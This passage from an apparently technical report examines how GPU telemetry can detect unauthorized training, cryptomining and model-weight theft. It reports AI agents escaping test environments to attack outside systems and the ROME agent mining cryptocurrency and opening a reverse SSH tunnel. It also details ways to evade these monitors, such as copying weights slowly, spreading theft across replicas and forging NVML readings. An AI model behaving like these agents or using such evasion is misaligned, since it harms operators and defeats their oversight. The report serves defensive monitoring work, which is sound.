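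These rates count only real training. A detector that flagged everything would score 100 percent, so the rates are useful only alongside a false-positive rate. They also depend on the classifier staying secret, since an attacker who obtains it can search for its blind spots. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested four disguises, which reduced the attacker's training speed by 28 to 69 percent. They credit Rahman and Tajdari with an average of 98.2 percent against unseen disguises, but that number is the accuracy on the whole collection of runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's main objection is that software under an operator's control can forge NVML readings, a possibility that Rahman and Tajdari exclude by assumption.

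### 881,000 flags a day

A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent sounds low until it is applied to a large cluster. Suppose 10,000 GPUs do only permitted inference and other non-training work. Each produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, so the number of false flags is

10,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 881,000 a day.

The number doubles if a new window starts every 15 seconds, as in the experiment. If ten of the 10,000 GPUs were secretly training, the detector would correctly flag about 28,500 of their windows, but these would make up only 3 percent of all flags. Precision in the experiment was 97.4 percent because about half of the windows came from training.

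Nobody could review 881,000 alarms a day, but the flagged windows are not separate incidents. How far the number can be cut depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. If they are independent, each GPU has about 88 false flags a day at random times. Requiring five flagged windows in a row would then eliminate almost all of them, because the probability of five consecutive errors is 0.0306 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 37 million. But the same 881,000 flags could instead come from 306 GPUs whose work resembles training all day, and requiring more consecutive windows would not remove any of those GPUs from the list.

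The table compares three rules under these two assumptions. For the last row, every job uses eight GPUs for eight hours, which gives 3,750 jobs a day.

| Rule | Errors independent | Same work always misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Flag each window | 881,000 flags, on all 10,000 GPUs | 881,000 flags, on 306 GPUs |
| Flag a GPU after five flagged windows in a row | Fewer than 1 false alarm a day | 306 GPUs |
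| Flag a job if over half of its windows are flagged | Practically none | About 115 jobs a day |

Real errors probably fall between the two columns, closer to the second. A program tends to repeat the same operations, so if one of its windows looks like training, the next is likely to look similar. Overlapping windows also share half of their readings. The experiment contained 537 runs without training, and about 16 misclassified runs of average length would produce the whole 3.06 percent. The 26,496 windows therefore make the estimate look more precise than it is.

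Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms. The random forest gives a probability, so an operator can require 95 percent instead of 50 percent before flagging a window. If this lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, the cluster would produce 28,800 flags a day instead of 881,000. But a higher threshold also lowers recall, and the drop is likely to be largest for disguised training because its windows are the least clear.

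Decisions about whole jobs are more practical, since each job has an owner who can explain it. But the operator has to measure the error rate per job on complete jobs from its own cluster, because it can't be calculated from the rate per window. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test multi-user inference services or data-processing pipelines, which fill many commercial clusters. A majority rule would also miss a job that spends 20 percent of its time on unauthorized training.

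### Looking for a change instead of a type

Rahman and Tajdari's method requires labelled examples of training. An unsupervised detector instead looks for readings that differ from earlier ones, so in principle it could notice unauthorized work of any kind. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is believing*, built such a system for cloud operators, who can read the hardware but usually can't look inside a customer's virtual machine.

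Their system, called Unveil, samples about 400 readings from each server every 100 milliseconds. They cover the CPU, memory, storage and network as well as the GPU. Every second, it summarises the last three seconds and compares them with all earlier windows of the same run, using three statistical methods:

- The Z-score measures how far each feature is from its earlier average.
- Mahalanobis distance does this for all features together, taking account of how they normally vary with one another.
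- An isolation forest splits the data at random and looks for windows that a few splits are enough to separate from the rest.

Unveil flags a window if at least two methods flag it. It then compares the most unusual readings with a library of known faults, such as a process running on the wrong processor or a GPU with reduced power. When Chen and colleagues limited the power of GPUs that were serving a language model, throughput fell by 7 percent and Unveil detected the problem in 33.6 seconds.

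The target was inefficiency, though, and unauthorized work is a different problem. Unveil builds its initial reference from the first five windows, which cover only seven seconds. If a job is unauthorized from the start, Unveil treats its behaviour as normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for faults that are present and stable from the start. Unveil has a better chance of noticing a legitimate job that switches to something else, but it gradually absorbs the new behaviour into its reference over later windows.

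Normal jobs also change phase, for example from loading data to computing. In a test with labelled phases, only 1 percent of the flagged windows coincided with a transition. This helps avoid false alarms, but a switch to unauthorized work is also a transition. The experiment did not test whether Unveil would detect such a switch.

The number of flags is another obstacle. Each of the three methods flags roughly the most unusual 1 percent of windows, which could mean about 860 windows a day per server even if nothing is wrong. Unveil filters these out with a library of known faults. None of the flagged windows in healthy runs matched a known fault, while 40 percent of those in runs with deliberate faults matched the expected one. An unauthorized job would have no entry in the library, so its flagged windows would go into the log of unexplained anomalies.

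*eACGM* (2025) includes a test closer to an intrusion, with extra processes on an occupied GPU. Its system clusters readings such as utilization, memory use and temperature, and flags those that don't fit the clusters well. When several processes shared a GPU, it identified the resulting anomalies with 65 percent accuracy. That is well below the result for recognizing training, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

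### Comparing each kernel with an approved version

A stricter approach is to record how approved code behaves and reject anything that deviates. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) does this with hardware counters on a V100 and an RTX 4060. It reads the counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling tools, which gives more detail about a running program than NVML.

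ShadowScope first runs each approved program in a trusted setting and stores traces of events such as instructions executed and memory reads. It adds a small marker kernel before and after every real kernel. The markers perform a rare type of memory operation, and the resulting spikes divide the trace into one segment per kernel. In later runs, ShadowScope compares each segment with its stored counterpart. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and four mismatches in a row trigger an alarm.

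Almusaddar and colleagues tested this on four attacks, with 100 normal traces and 100 attack traces for each program.

| Attack | Average recall | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a kernel through a memory error | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer, which flips memory bits by rapid access | 100% | 4% | 12% |
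| Slowing down other programs' memory access | 100% | 4% | 12% |

The 25 percent came from a sorting program whose kernels ran so briefly that the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for each. The 12 percent came from a compression program with fewer than 50 readings per kernel. Short kernels are therefore a problem even for a profiling tool, and the method could not work with the exporter's 30-second values. In production, a service that checked one trace a minute at a false-positive rate of 4 percent would raise about 58 false alarms a day.

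ShadowScope comes closer than the other detectors to checking authorization, because its stored traces work as a list of approved code. This suits a server that runs the same model for months, but the list would never be complete on a research cluster where users write new kernels every day. CUPTI also records only kernels in the same program context as the profiler, so ShadowScope would miss a separate program started by an intruder unless that program disturbed the approved kernels enough to change their traces.

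### From a type of work to a violation

GPU activity can indicate that a job is training, but not whether the training is allowed, which depends on a decision recorded elsewhere. On a cluster reserved for inference, any training breaks the rule, so a reliable classifier finds violations directly. On a research cluster where most jobs are training runs, the same classifier is almost useless for this purpose, because it gives an intruder's training run the same label as everyone else's.

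An operator can ask users to declare the type of work when they submit a job, then compare the declaration with the classifier's result. If a job declared as inference looks like training for three hours, the operator has reason to ask its owner about it. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a service that fine-tunes its model on recent data. The comparison doesn't detect unauthorized work that matches the declared type, such as an intruder running inference with a stolen model on an inference cluster.

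Identifying the type of work a GPU is doing can fail to reveal a violation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The violation was in what the models did over the network. The GPUs running them were presumably doing inference that OpenAI itself had started, so a correct classification of the workload would have raised no alarm.

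Public accounts attribute the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face to evidence other than GPU telemetry. According to the software developer Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents. Three days later, OpenAI found an attack on its own Artifactory server, which stores software packages, and on July 20 it realized that the two attacks were connected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed several signs of models exploiting security flaws. In ROME's case, the evidence came from a firewall. No known incident report from 2026 credits GPU telemetry with exposing an AI agent's unauthorized work.

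OpenAI's planned changes also focus on the network and the models' behaviour. CyberScoop lists tighter limits on network access during tests, isolation of risky projects and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, with alerts to staff within 30 minutes.

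## Can the counters reveal cryptocurrency mining?

Cryptocurrency mining should be easier to recognize than most unauthorized work because it is repetitive. For a currency such as Bitcoin, the miner combines a batch of recent transactions with a trial number and computes a hash, a fixed-length value that looks random. If the hash falls below a limit set by the currency's network, the miner earns new coins. Otherwise it changes the number and tries again. The attempts don't depend on one another, so a GPU can make millions every second without waiting for new data.

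### What mining does to a GPU

The counter readings depend on the hashing algorithm. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes processor-oriented algorithms, such as Bitcoin's SHA-256, from memory-oriented ones, such as the one Monero used at the time. Several currencies often share an algorithm, so a detector has to learn fewer patterns than there are currencies.

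SHA-256 mining works on an 80-byte input that fits inside an SM, so it keeps the arithmetic units busy and hardly uses device memory. Ethash, the algorithm Ethereum used until it ended mining in 2022, instead reads 8,192 bytes per hash, in 64 blocks of 128 bytes, from a table of several gigabytes in device memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* reports 164 million hashes per second on a card that NVIDIA built for mining. That rate requires about 1.3 terabytes of memory reads per second, close to the card's limit of roughly 1.5, so device-memory activity should be near the top of its practical range.

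Neither kind of mining needs much PCIe traffic, because the host only sends new work and collects the occasional successful result. NVIDIA cut the mining card's link to four lanes of PCIe 1.1, which carry about 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 32 gigabytes for an ordinary modern card. Tom's Hardware notes that mining performance doesn't depend on this link, but that such a slow one would badly hurt most AI and scientific work.

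Tensor activity should be near zero for most mining algorithms, which shift, add and combine bits instead of multiplying matrices. This is an inference from the algorithms, since no published measurement of tensor activity during mining seems to exist. Bytom, one of the currencies Gangwal and colleagues tested, is an exception because its algorithm is built around matrix multiplication.

The table compares the readings to expect from mining with those from training and from a language model answering requests. The entries are based on how each workload operates, not on a single experiment.

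| Reading | Compute-heavy mining | Memory-heavy mining | Training | Language-model inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Near 100%, steady | Near 100%, steady | High, with pauses | Follows requests |
| Power | High, steady | High, steady | High, often rhythmic | Follows requests |
| Memory utilization | Low | High | Moderate to high | High while generating text |
| PCIe traffic | Near zero | Near zero | Bursts of training data and saved progress | Low after the model has loaded |
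| Tensor activity | Near zero | Near zero | High | High while reading a prompt, lower while generating |
| NVLink traffic | None | None | Heavy across several GPUs | Heavy if the model is split between GPUs |

Basic NVML readings cover the first four rows, including the most useful difference, that mining stays steady for hours. The last two rows need profiling counters.

Memory-heavy mining and text generation are the hardest workloads to tell apart. To generate each token, a language model reads its weights from device memory and does relatively little arithmetic on them. A busy inference server can therefore show high memory activity, modest tensor activity and little PCIe traffic. The operator can compare the GPU's power draw with the request counts recorded by the inference software. If the GPU draws 300 watts while the service handles no requests, another program is probably running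 on it.

Low tensor activity separates mining from most AI work, but not from rendering, video processing or many scientific simulations, which also run for hours without using the tensor cores. A rule based on tensor activity would work well on a cluster that runs only AI models, but it would flag legitimate jobs on a university cluster that also runs these other programs.

### NVIDIA's mining detector

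NVIDIA has published a detector that uses only NVML-type readings. It is part of Morpheus, a toolkit for building security pipelines, and NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* explains how to run it. The model uses XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model calculates a probability of mining for each record in an nvidia-smi log, and the pipeline marks the record as mining if the probability exceeds 0.5.

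Each log record has 176 columns, of which the model reads 18. Nine change with the workload:

- device memory used and free
- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- temperature and power
- graphics, SM and memory clocks

The other nine are limits and settings, such as the maximum clock speeds and the temperature at which the GPU slows down. They help interpret the changing values, since 250 watts is close to the limit on some cards and moderate on others. But if the miners in the training data ran on one type of card and the harmless programs on another, the model could learn to recognize the card from these values instead of detecting the mining. NVIDIA's guide doesn't list the GPUs or miners that produced the training data, so a user can't rule this out.

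The model's 18 inputs include neither tensor activity nor PCIe traffic. Morpheus's default configuration lists PCIe columns, but the example command replaces that list with a shorter one. The model also classifies each moment separately. A training job and a miner might both draw 280 watts at 99 percent utilization in a given second, and the model can't compare that reading with one from ten minutes earlier. An operator could partly correct for this by averaging the model's probabilities over an hour.

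In its example, NVIDIA runs the model on 1,242 records from a log known to contain mining, and the output changes from false to true partway through. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* describes the task as separating mining and GPU malware from normal work such as machine-learning training, and calls the model "an example of a binary classifier". But the guide also suggests taking corrective action when the model detects mining. The guide gives no recall or false-positive rate, so automatic action would be unwise until an operator has run the model on a few weeks of known jobs and counted the false flags.

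NVIDIA has also connected Morpheus to Cyber-AI, a product for monitoring data-center networks. According to NVIDIA's *Morpheus Integration*, an administrator must turn on GPU counter collection, after which a Morpheus container looks for mining and writes its findings to event files. The instructions use a different model, a random forest whose file name contains "crypto_resnet". ResNet is a family of image-recognition networks, so the name suggests that NVIDIA trained the forest to distinguish mining from image-recognition work. If so, it would need separate testing on language-model workloads.

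### Tests on personal computers

The published tests that give error rates used personal computers or small collections of programs. For *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024), Tanana read nvidia-smi on a Windows computer with a consumer graphics card, a 12 GB GeForce 3060. Cryptojacking is mining on someone else's computer without permission. Tanana ran three configurations of XMRig, a legitimate mining program that criminals often use, and compared them with the modelling program Blender, the stress test FurMark and the game Elden Ring.

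The miners averaged about 92 percent GPU utilization and filled at least 96 percent of the GPU's memory. Their utilization was also steadier, with an average deviation below 3.1, compared with at least 4.7 for Blender and the game. FurMark's utilization was as steady as the miners', but its memory use showed it was harmless. Tanana combined these differences into a short decision tree.

On new programs, the tree detected eight of ten XMRig configurations (a reported recall of 80 percent) and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, the benchmark PassMark (a reported false-positive rate of 20 percent). Both samples are tiny, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1 to 72 percent. All the miners were versions of XMRig, and none was live malware.

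The two configurations that escaped detection varied their load between 60 and 90 percent. If they averaged 75 percent, they lost less than a fifth of the usual miner's computing time. Gangwal and colleagues had assumed that attackers would not slow their mining to avoid detection, but these results suggest that attackers might not need to slow it much.

Tanana's thresholds would also work poorly on AI servers. Legitimate work could be mistaken for mining, because many inference programs reserve most of the device memory when they start, and a long training run can use the GPU as steadily as a miner does. Miners could also be missed, because one that fills a 12-gigabyte card may occupy only a fraction of an 80-gigabyte one.

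*Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, a 2023 paper by Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, reported a much higher detection rate. According to Tanana's summary, CPU counters detected mining on CPUs with 96 percent accuracy but were not enough to find GPU miners. Adding fan speed, temperature, power, memory utilization and GPU utilization raised the detection rate for GPU miners to 99.86 percent. Tanana objects that temperature and fan speed overlap and also depend on the room, the card and its cooling.

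Gangwal and colleagues used counters in the Intel processors of two laptops to detect cryptocurrency mining. The "HPC" in their title stands for hardware performance counters. They didn't read any GPU counters, although their work is sometimes cited in discussions of GPU monitoring. They recorded 28 processor and operating-system events ten times a second while running 11 miners and 11 other programs, and they reported near-perfect classification from samples as short as five seconds. The result supports the idea that a repeated hash leaves a recognizable pattern in detailed counters, but NVML offers nothing as detailed as counts of cache misses and mispredicted branches.

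A sensor outside the computer can pick up the pattern too. Xiao and colleagues, in *MagTracer* (2023), placed a small magnetic sensor against the machine's case to measure the field from the GPU's power lines. They say the signal is distinctive because mining algorithms combine heavy computation with limits on memory speed. According to Tanana's summary, tests on 14 GPU models gave a recall above 98 percent and a false-positive rate below 0.7 percent. An intruder who controls the computer can't alter the sensor's reading remotely, but a data center would need sensors on every server.

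### Tests on data-center GPUs

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a detection rate for mining on data-center GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari come closest, with 36 mining runs in their dataset, but their classifier only separates training from everything else, so it puts mining in the same class as rendering and scientific computing. Its low false-positive rate suggests it seldom mistakes mining for training, but the researchers don't report a separate error rate for the 36 runs. They also tested training jobs that imitated mining, because a developer might try to pass off forbidden training as a less serious offence.

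The simulated miner on an L40S drew twice the idle power at a reported utilization of zero. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* reports that the card's SM clock stayed at about 2,420 megahertz throughout. A high clock and raised power at zero utilization would justify a closer look, but a simulated miner on a single card can't show how often real miners produce that combination.

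An operator could fill this gap fairly cheaply by running several mining algorithms on each GPU model in the cluster, at full and reduced speed, and comparing them with complete examples of the cluster's normal jobs. Some miners should share a GPU with an inference server to match real use. Tanana lists detecting mining alongside other GPU-heavy programs, including AI training, as an unsolved problem.

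### The ShadowRay attacks

Real attacks on AI clusters have differed from the laboratory tests, which mostly ran one miner on an otherwise idle GPU. The best-documented cases involve Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI work across many servers. Anyone who can reach a Ray dashboard can submit a job to the cluster without a password. The developers intended Ray for closed networks and regard the lack of a password as a design choice, but many operators have left Ray open to the internet.

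According to The Hacker News (2025), the first wave of attacks, called ShadowRay, took place between September 2023 and March 2024. In November 2025, researchers at the security company Oligo described a second wave in *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). They say they returned to Ray after noticing it in customers' systems. They then found compromised clusters elsewhere and identified the miners from job histories on open dashboards, process names, the attackers' code repositories and statistics from a mining pool, a service that lets miners combine their work and share the reward.

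The attackers first submitted a job that made the target contact an address they controlled, which confirmed that the server would run their commands. A second job counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60 percent of them. The attackers then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every active server. They gave the miner names like those of system services, and a scheduled task downloaded their script again every 15 minutes.

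Lumelsky and Elbaz found processors at full load on 60 percent of the machines in one cluster of more than a thousand servers. The average for the cluster would look moderate, but readings for individual servers would show that most were fully busy and the rest were idle. If GPUs followed the same pattern, a record for each GPU would reveal more than the cluster-wide average on a dashboard.

Comparing GPU activity with the scheduler's job list would not necessarily have caught the attack, because the attackers submitted their mining through Ray and the busy GPUs would have had matching jobs. The operator would also have needed to check who submitted each job and what it was for.

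The ShadowRay evidence includes GPU readings, but they are ambiguous. On a cluster of A100s, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed GPU utilization of 0 percent. Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret this as a hidden miner, and Wiz, another security company, also says that the attackers hid GPU use from Ray's metrics. However, a loaded model waiting for requests would produce the same two values. A direct NVML reading of the board's power would have helped distinguish the two, since a working miner draws far more power than an idle model. If a miner was holding that memory, Tanana's 96 percent threshold would have missed it, because 23.9 gigabytes is about 60 percent of the smaller A100's memory and 30 percent of the larger one's.

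Some of the mining may have left no trace on the GPUs. The attackers used XMRig to mine Monero, and since 2019 Monero's algorithm has favoured CPUs. GPU telemetry can't detect a miner that runs on the CPU, even on a GPU server. In the later phase, the attackers added the GPU miner Rigel, and their script called nvidia-smi to check whether a server had a GPU.

### The ROME agent

A firewall alert exposed ROME, the AI agent that mined cryptocurrency on its own training GPUs. In *Let It Flow* (2025), ROME's developers say they initially suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations returned at irregular times in several training runs.

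The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and with records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the developers could see in the logs that it had started those actions itself. In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer send commands back in. The system telemetry helped explain an alert that had already come from the network, but the paper doesn't specify whether that telemetry included GPU readings.

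ROME's mining would have been hard to detect from GPU readings alone, because reinforcement learning alternates between generating actions and updating the model, so normal readings are uneven. A long stretch of high power with no tensor activity might have stood out, but *Let It Flow* doesn't report how long the mining lasted or how many GPUs it used.

Neither account attributes the discovery to billing. When a company rents a server by the hour, mining on it doesn't change the price. A bill is more useful when an intruder starts additional servers, but it may arrive weeks later. The costs can still be large. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so mining on eight of them for 30 days would use about $17,000 to $23,000 of rented capacity.

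### What cloud providers look for

The main cloud providers' mining detectors rely chiefly on evidence other than GPU counters. Amazon's GuardDuty checks network-flow records and DNS queries against known mining services. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection scans the memory of running virtual machines for mining software, and Microsoft's Defender for Cloud looks for processes and commands associated with mining. These methods can identify the mining service being contacted or the mining program itself, which NVML readings can't.

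Network detection also has weaknesses. The ShadowRay attackers encrypted their connection to the mining pool and used port 443, the usual port for secure websites. Encryption hides the messages but not their destination address, so a list of known pools could still catch this traffic unless the attacker routes it through a new, unlisted server. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules and packet inspection are too slow to identify new and encrypted mining threats, and instead looks for traffic patterns that don't depend on content.

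GPU readings are most likely to give the first alert when the GPU should be idle. An intruder who mines over an encrypted connection to an unknown server may evade the network rules, but can't mine at full speed on an unallocated GPU without raising its power draw for hours. The same applies to an inference cluster at night, provided the operator records how many requests the models receive. On a GPU running an approved job, telemetry more often confirms an alert from elsewhere. If a firewall reports traffic to a mining pool at 02:14, the operator can look for GPUs whose power draw rose and tensor activity fell around then. The operator can then examine the processes on those servers before the miner stops or someone restarts the machine.

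## Can the counters reveal an unexpected read of model weights?

A thief needs to read a model's weights only once, which can take seconds, whereas a miner has to work for hours to earn anything. GPU counters register the read only if the data comes out of a GPU, and the same weights are usually also in the files that the server loads them from.

### Routes out of a server

Copying the weight files is the simplest way to steal the model. An intruder with access to the storage system can send them to another machine without running anything on a GPU, so the theft doesn't change any DCGM reading. The same is true of reading a copy of the weights that remains in host memory after loading. An operator can detect these reads only from file-access logs, storage traffic and network records.

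The counters become relevant once the intruder reads from device memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that serving software copies the weights there when it starts and leaves them unchanged while it answers requests. The defence it describes scatters the weights around device memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents can't easily reassemble the model.

Data usually leaves device memory over PCIe to the host, which raises the GPU's outgoing traffic (field 1009). A copy engine moves the data without running a kernel, so GPU utilization and SM activity can both stay at zero.

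A copy to another GPU over NVLink raises the bytes sent (field 1011) on the first GPU and the bytes received (field 1012) on the second. The exporter publishes neither field by default, and the PCIe counters might not rise during the copy. To get the weights out of the server, the intruder then has to send them from the second GPU, so the PCIe traffic may appear on a GPU that never ran the model.

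Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read GPU memory without first copying the data to host memory. In a typical server the data still crosses PCIe, so DCGM's field 1009 should rise while the host's processor and memory show little activity. Field 92 reports how much is in use of BAR1, the address window through which other devices reach the GPU's memory. A process that exposes a large part of the weights to a network card may raise this reading, but an intruder could keep it low by exposing a small piece at a time.

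| Route | What should move | What need not move |
|---|---|---|
| Files in storage, or a copy in host memory | Nothing on the GPU | Every GPU counter |
| Device memory to host over PCIe | PCIe bytes sent (1009) | GPU utilization, SM activity, NVLink |
| Device memory to another GPU over NVLink | NVLink bytes sent (1011) and, on the other GPU, received (1012) | PCIe traffic, until the data leaves the second GPU |
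| Device memory to a network card | PCIe bytes sent (1009), perhaps BAR1 use (92) | GPU utilization, SM activity, host memory |
| A device listening on the PCIe bus | Nothing beyond the ordinary load (1010) | Every other counter |

On the GH200, the GPU and CPU exchange data over a chip-to-chip link instead. NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums*, a list of NVML readings, includes that link's speed, status and errors but no count of bytes. Operators of these servers should copy a known amount of data to the host and check which counter, if any, increases by that amount.

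The last row of the table comes from *Hermes Attack* (2020), in which an attacker attaches a device to the PCIe bus and records the traffic between host and GPU. If the host is loading a model at the time, the counters record an ordinary load, because the weights cross the bus once, as they do at every start. An attacker who arrives later might have to force a restart. The unplanned restart would be a clue, visible in the counters as a drop in device memory use followed by gigabytes of incoming traffic.

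Jain and colleagues also describe an attack they call TunnelS, in which another host with a modified driver reads device memory through idle PCIe capacity. They say extracting 48 gigabytes takes about 45 seconds, or 1.1 gigabytes per second, which is enough to stand out in field 1009 on a quiet server. However, their account doesn't match what seems to be the original paper. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a covert channel that undermines the isolation between MIG instances and carries more than 25 kilobits per second while the victim trains a neural network. At 25 kilobits per second, extracting a 140-gigabyte model would take about 17 months. The claim of fast extraction therefore rests on Jain and colleagues' description.

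### One more read among thousands

Ordinary inference raises device-memory activity (field 1005), just as an unexpected read of the weights would, because the GPU reads the weights on every forward pass.

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes. An operator might split them evenly across eight A100s, with 17.5 gigabytes on each. If the server makes 40 forward passes a second, each GPU reads 700 gigabytes of weights per second, which is 45 percent of the A100's maximum memory bandwidth. Copying the weights to steal them requires one more read of the 17.5 gigabytes on each GPU, so over a minute each GPU reads its weights 2,401 times instead of 2,400.

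The copy also barely changes the reading while it runs, because PCIe is much slower than device memory. A copy at 25 gigabytes per second uses 1.6 percent of the A100's memory bandwidth. Ordinary changes in the number of requests would move both this counter and memory utilization (field 204) much more than the copy would.

### A copy of 140 gigabytes

Outgoing PCIe traffic is a better signal, because a server that only answers requests should rarely need to send its weights back to the host. At 50 gigabytes per second, which requires a PCIe 5.0 link, copying the 140 gigabytes takes 2.8 seconds. If the whole copy falls within one 30-second averaging window, the average rises by 4.7 gigabytes per second. An attacker can make the rise much smaller by copying the weights more slowly.

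| Time taken by the copy | Rate during the copy | Rise in a 30-second average |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds | 50 GB/s | 4.7 GB/s |
| 10 minutes | 233 MB/s | 233 MB/s |
| 1 hour | 39 MB/s | 39 MB/s |
| 1 day | 1.6 MB/s | 1.6 MB/s |
| 30 days | 54 KB/s | 54 KB/s |

The GPU in NVIDIA's sample exporter output was sending 33 megabytes per second, about 20 times the rate of the one-day copy. A rate threshold would have to be well above that background traffic to avoid constant false alarms, so it would miss the one-day copy.

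Splitting the model across GPUs also splits the signal. With eight GPUs, each sends 17.5 gigabytes, and the fast copy raises each one's 30-second average by about 580 megabytes per second. An alert rule should therefore add up the traffic of the GPUs that hold parts of the same model. Even that can fail for a popular service, which may run a hundred identical copies of the model on different servers. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different hundredth of the model from each, which over a day would add only 16 kilobytes per second to each copy's traffic.

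Running totals are better than rates for detecting a slow copy. A server whose GPUs normally send a combined 627 kilobytes per second sends 54 gigabytes a day, and the theft would raise that to 194 gigabytes. If the GPUs normally send 33 megabytes per second, the daily total is 2.85 terabytes, and the theft would add only about 5 percent. The operator would notice that smaller increase only if daily traffic normally varied by much less than 5 percent, or if the operator could predict traffic from the number of requests.

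The total won't exactly match the model's size. DCGM's PCIe counts include protocol headers, and *Hermes Attack* gives the size of a packet header as 16 bytes and the maximum payload as 512. If every packet is full, 140 gigabytes of weights produce at least 144 gigabytes of counted traffic. With 128-byte payloads, they produce 157.5 gigabytes. A thief who copies raw device memory also copies whatever else is in it, such as the stored context of users' conversations. A thief who first compresses the weights to 4 bits per parameter needs to send only 35 gigabytes, although the compression would require some computation on the GPU.

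NVML has its own PCIe byte counts, but NVIDIA warns that they can wrap, or return to zero after reaching a maximum. The documentation entry doesn't give the maximum. If the counter had 32 bits, it would wrap every 4.3 gigabytes, and a collector that read it only before and after the copy would record an increase of about 2.6 gigabytes instead of 140. With 64 bits, wrapping would never matter in practice. An operator can test for 32-bit wrapping by sending 10 gigabytes over PCIe and checking how much the count increases.

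NVML offers separate NVLink counts with and without protocol overhead, which avoids the uncertainty about headers in DCGM's fields. The harder problem is the volume of normal traffic. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results in every layer. A 70-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 must exchange roughly 2.6 megabytes per token (16 kilobytes, twice in each of 80 layers). At 1,000 tokens per second, each GPU sends 140 gigabytes in under a minute without any theft.

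### Checkpoints and offloading

Some legitimate jobs also send the weights out over PCIe. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can resume after a failure. If the checkpoint contains only the weights, the GPUs send 140 gigabytes to the host, the same data in the same direction as in a theft. Many checkpoints also include the optimizer state, which brings the total to 980 gigabytes at a common 14 bytes per parameter. A run that saved just the weights every half hour would send 6.7 terabytes a day.

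When device memory is short, inference servers often offload the key-value cache, the stored context of a conversation, to host memory. For the Llama-sized model above, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens occupies 3.3 gigabytes. Offloading 43 such conversations moves as much data as stealing the model. A server that offloaded one a minute would average 55 megabytes per second, 34 times the rate of the one-day copy.

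Offloading during training can move even more data. One method keeps the optimizer in host memory and sends it a gradient (a suggested change) for every parameter at each update. At 2 bytes per gradient, that is 140 gigabytes per update for a model with 70 billion parameters. Some serving programs can also move an idle model's weights to host memory to free the GPU for another model, which would look the same as theft in the counters.

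These volumes are calculated from the models' dimensions. Jain and colleagues measured PCIe traffic for inference without offloading, on L40S GPUs running models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Traffic peaked at 6 gigabytes per second while the weights loaded, on a link capable of 32, and stayed low afterwards. The peak was incoming traffic (field 1010), so it would not trigger a rule based only on outgoing traffic. The low level afterwards suggests that a large outgoing transfer would stand out on a server dedicated to inference.

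Jain and colleagues' own defence would remove that advantage. One part of CloakLM fills the spare PCIe capacity with dummy transfers, so a thief's copy has to compete for the link. With traffic at about 30 gigabytes per second, the time to extract 48 gigabytes rose from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. But the copy would account for about 0.1 gigabytes per second of that traffic, and field 1009 can't separate it from the dummy transfers. The paper describes the dummy transfers as running during inference but reports the 30 gigabytes per second for model loading, so the effect on a live server is less certain. To slow theft and keep the counter usable, an operator would have to keep the dummy traffic constant or log its volume.

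On a server that saves checkpoints or offloads data, the operator can compare each large transfer with a record of what caused it. A 140-gigabyte transfer at 03:00 is unremarkable if the training program logged a checkpoint at that time and the storage system received a file of that size.

### A test with simulated weight theft

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon simulated weight copying in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*. They propose a separate chip, mounted on or beside the AI chip, to monitor its activity and temperature. To show that such readings can distinguish attacks from normal work, they recorded six workloads through NVML on L40S GPUs in a university cluster.

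The collector read 20 measurements ten times a second for about five minutes per workload. Each job had exclusive use of its GPU. Earlier recordings on shared GPUs had shown 99 percent utilization during supposedly idle periods, because other users' jobs were running on the same cards.

The six workloads were:

- an idle GPU
- "training", a continuous multiplication of matrices with 8,192 rows and columns
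- "inference", a two-layer network with pauses of 40 milliseconds between batches
- a simulated miner, which used the same matrix-multiplication kernel as the training workload
- weight copying, a loop that repeatedly transferred 1 gigabyte from the GPU to host memory and ran no kernels
- memory hammering, which read the same rows of device memory over and over to provoke errors

The table gives the main results. A dash marks a value that the paper's text doesn't state.

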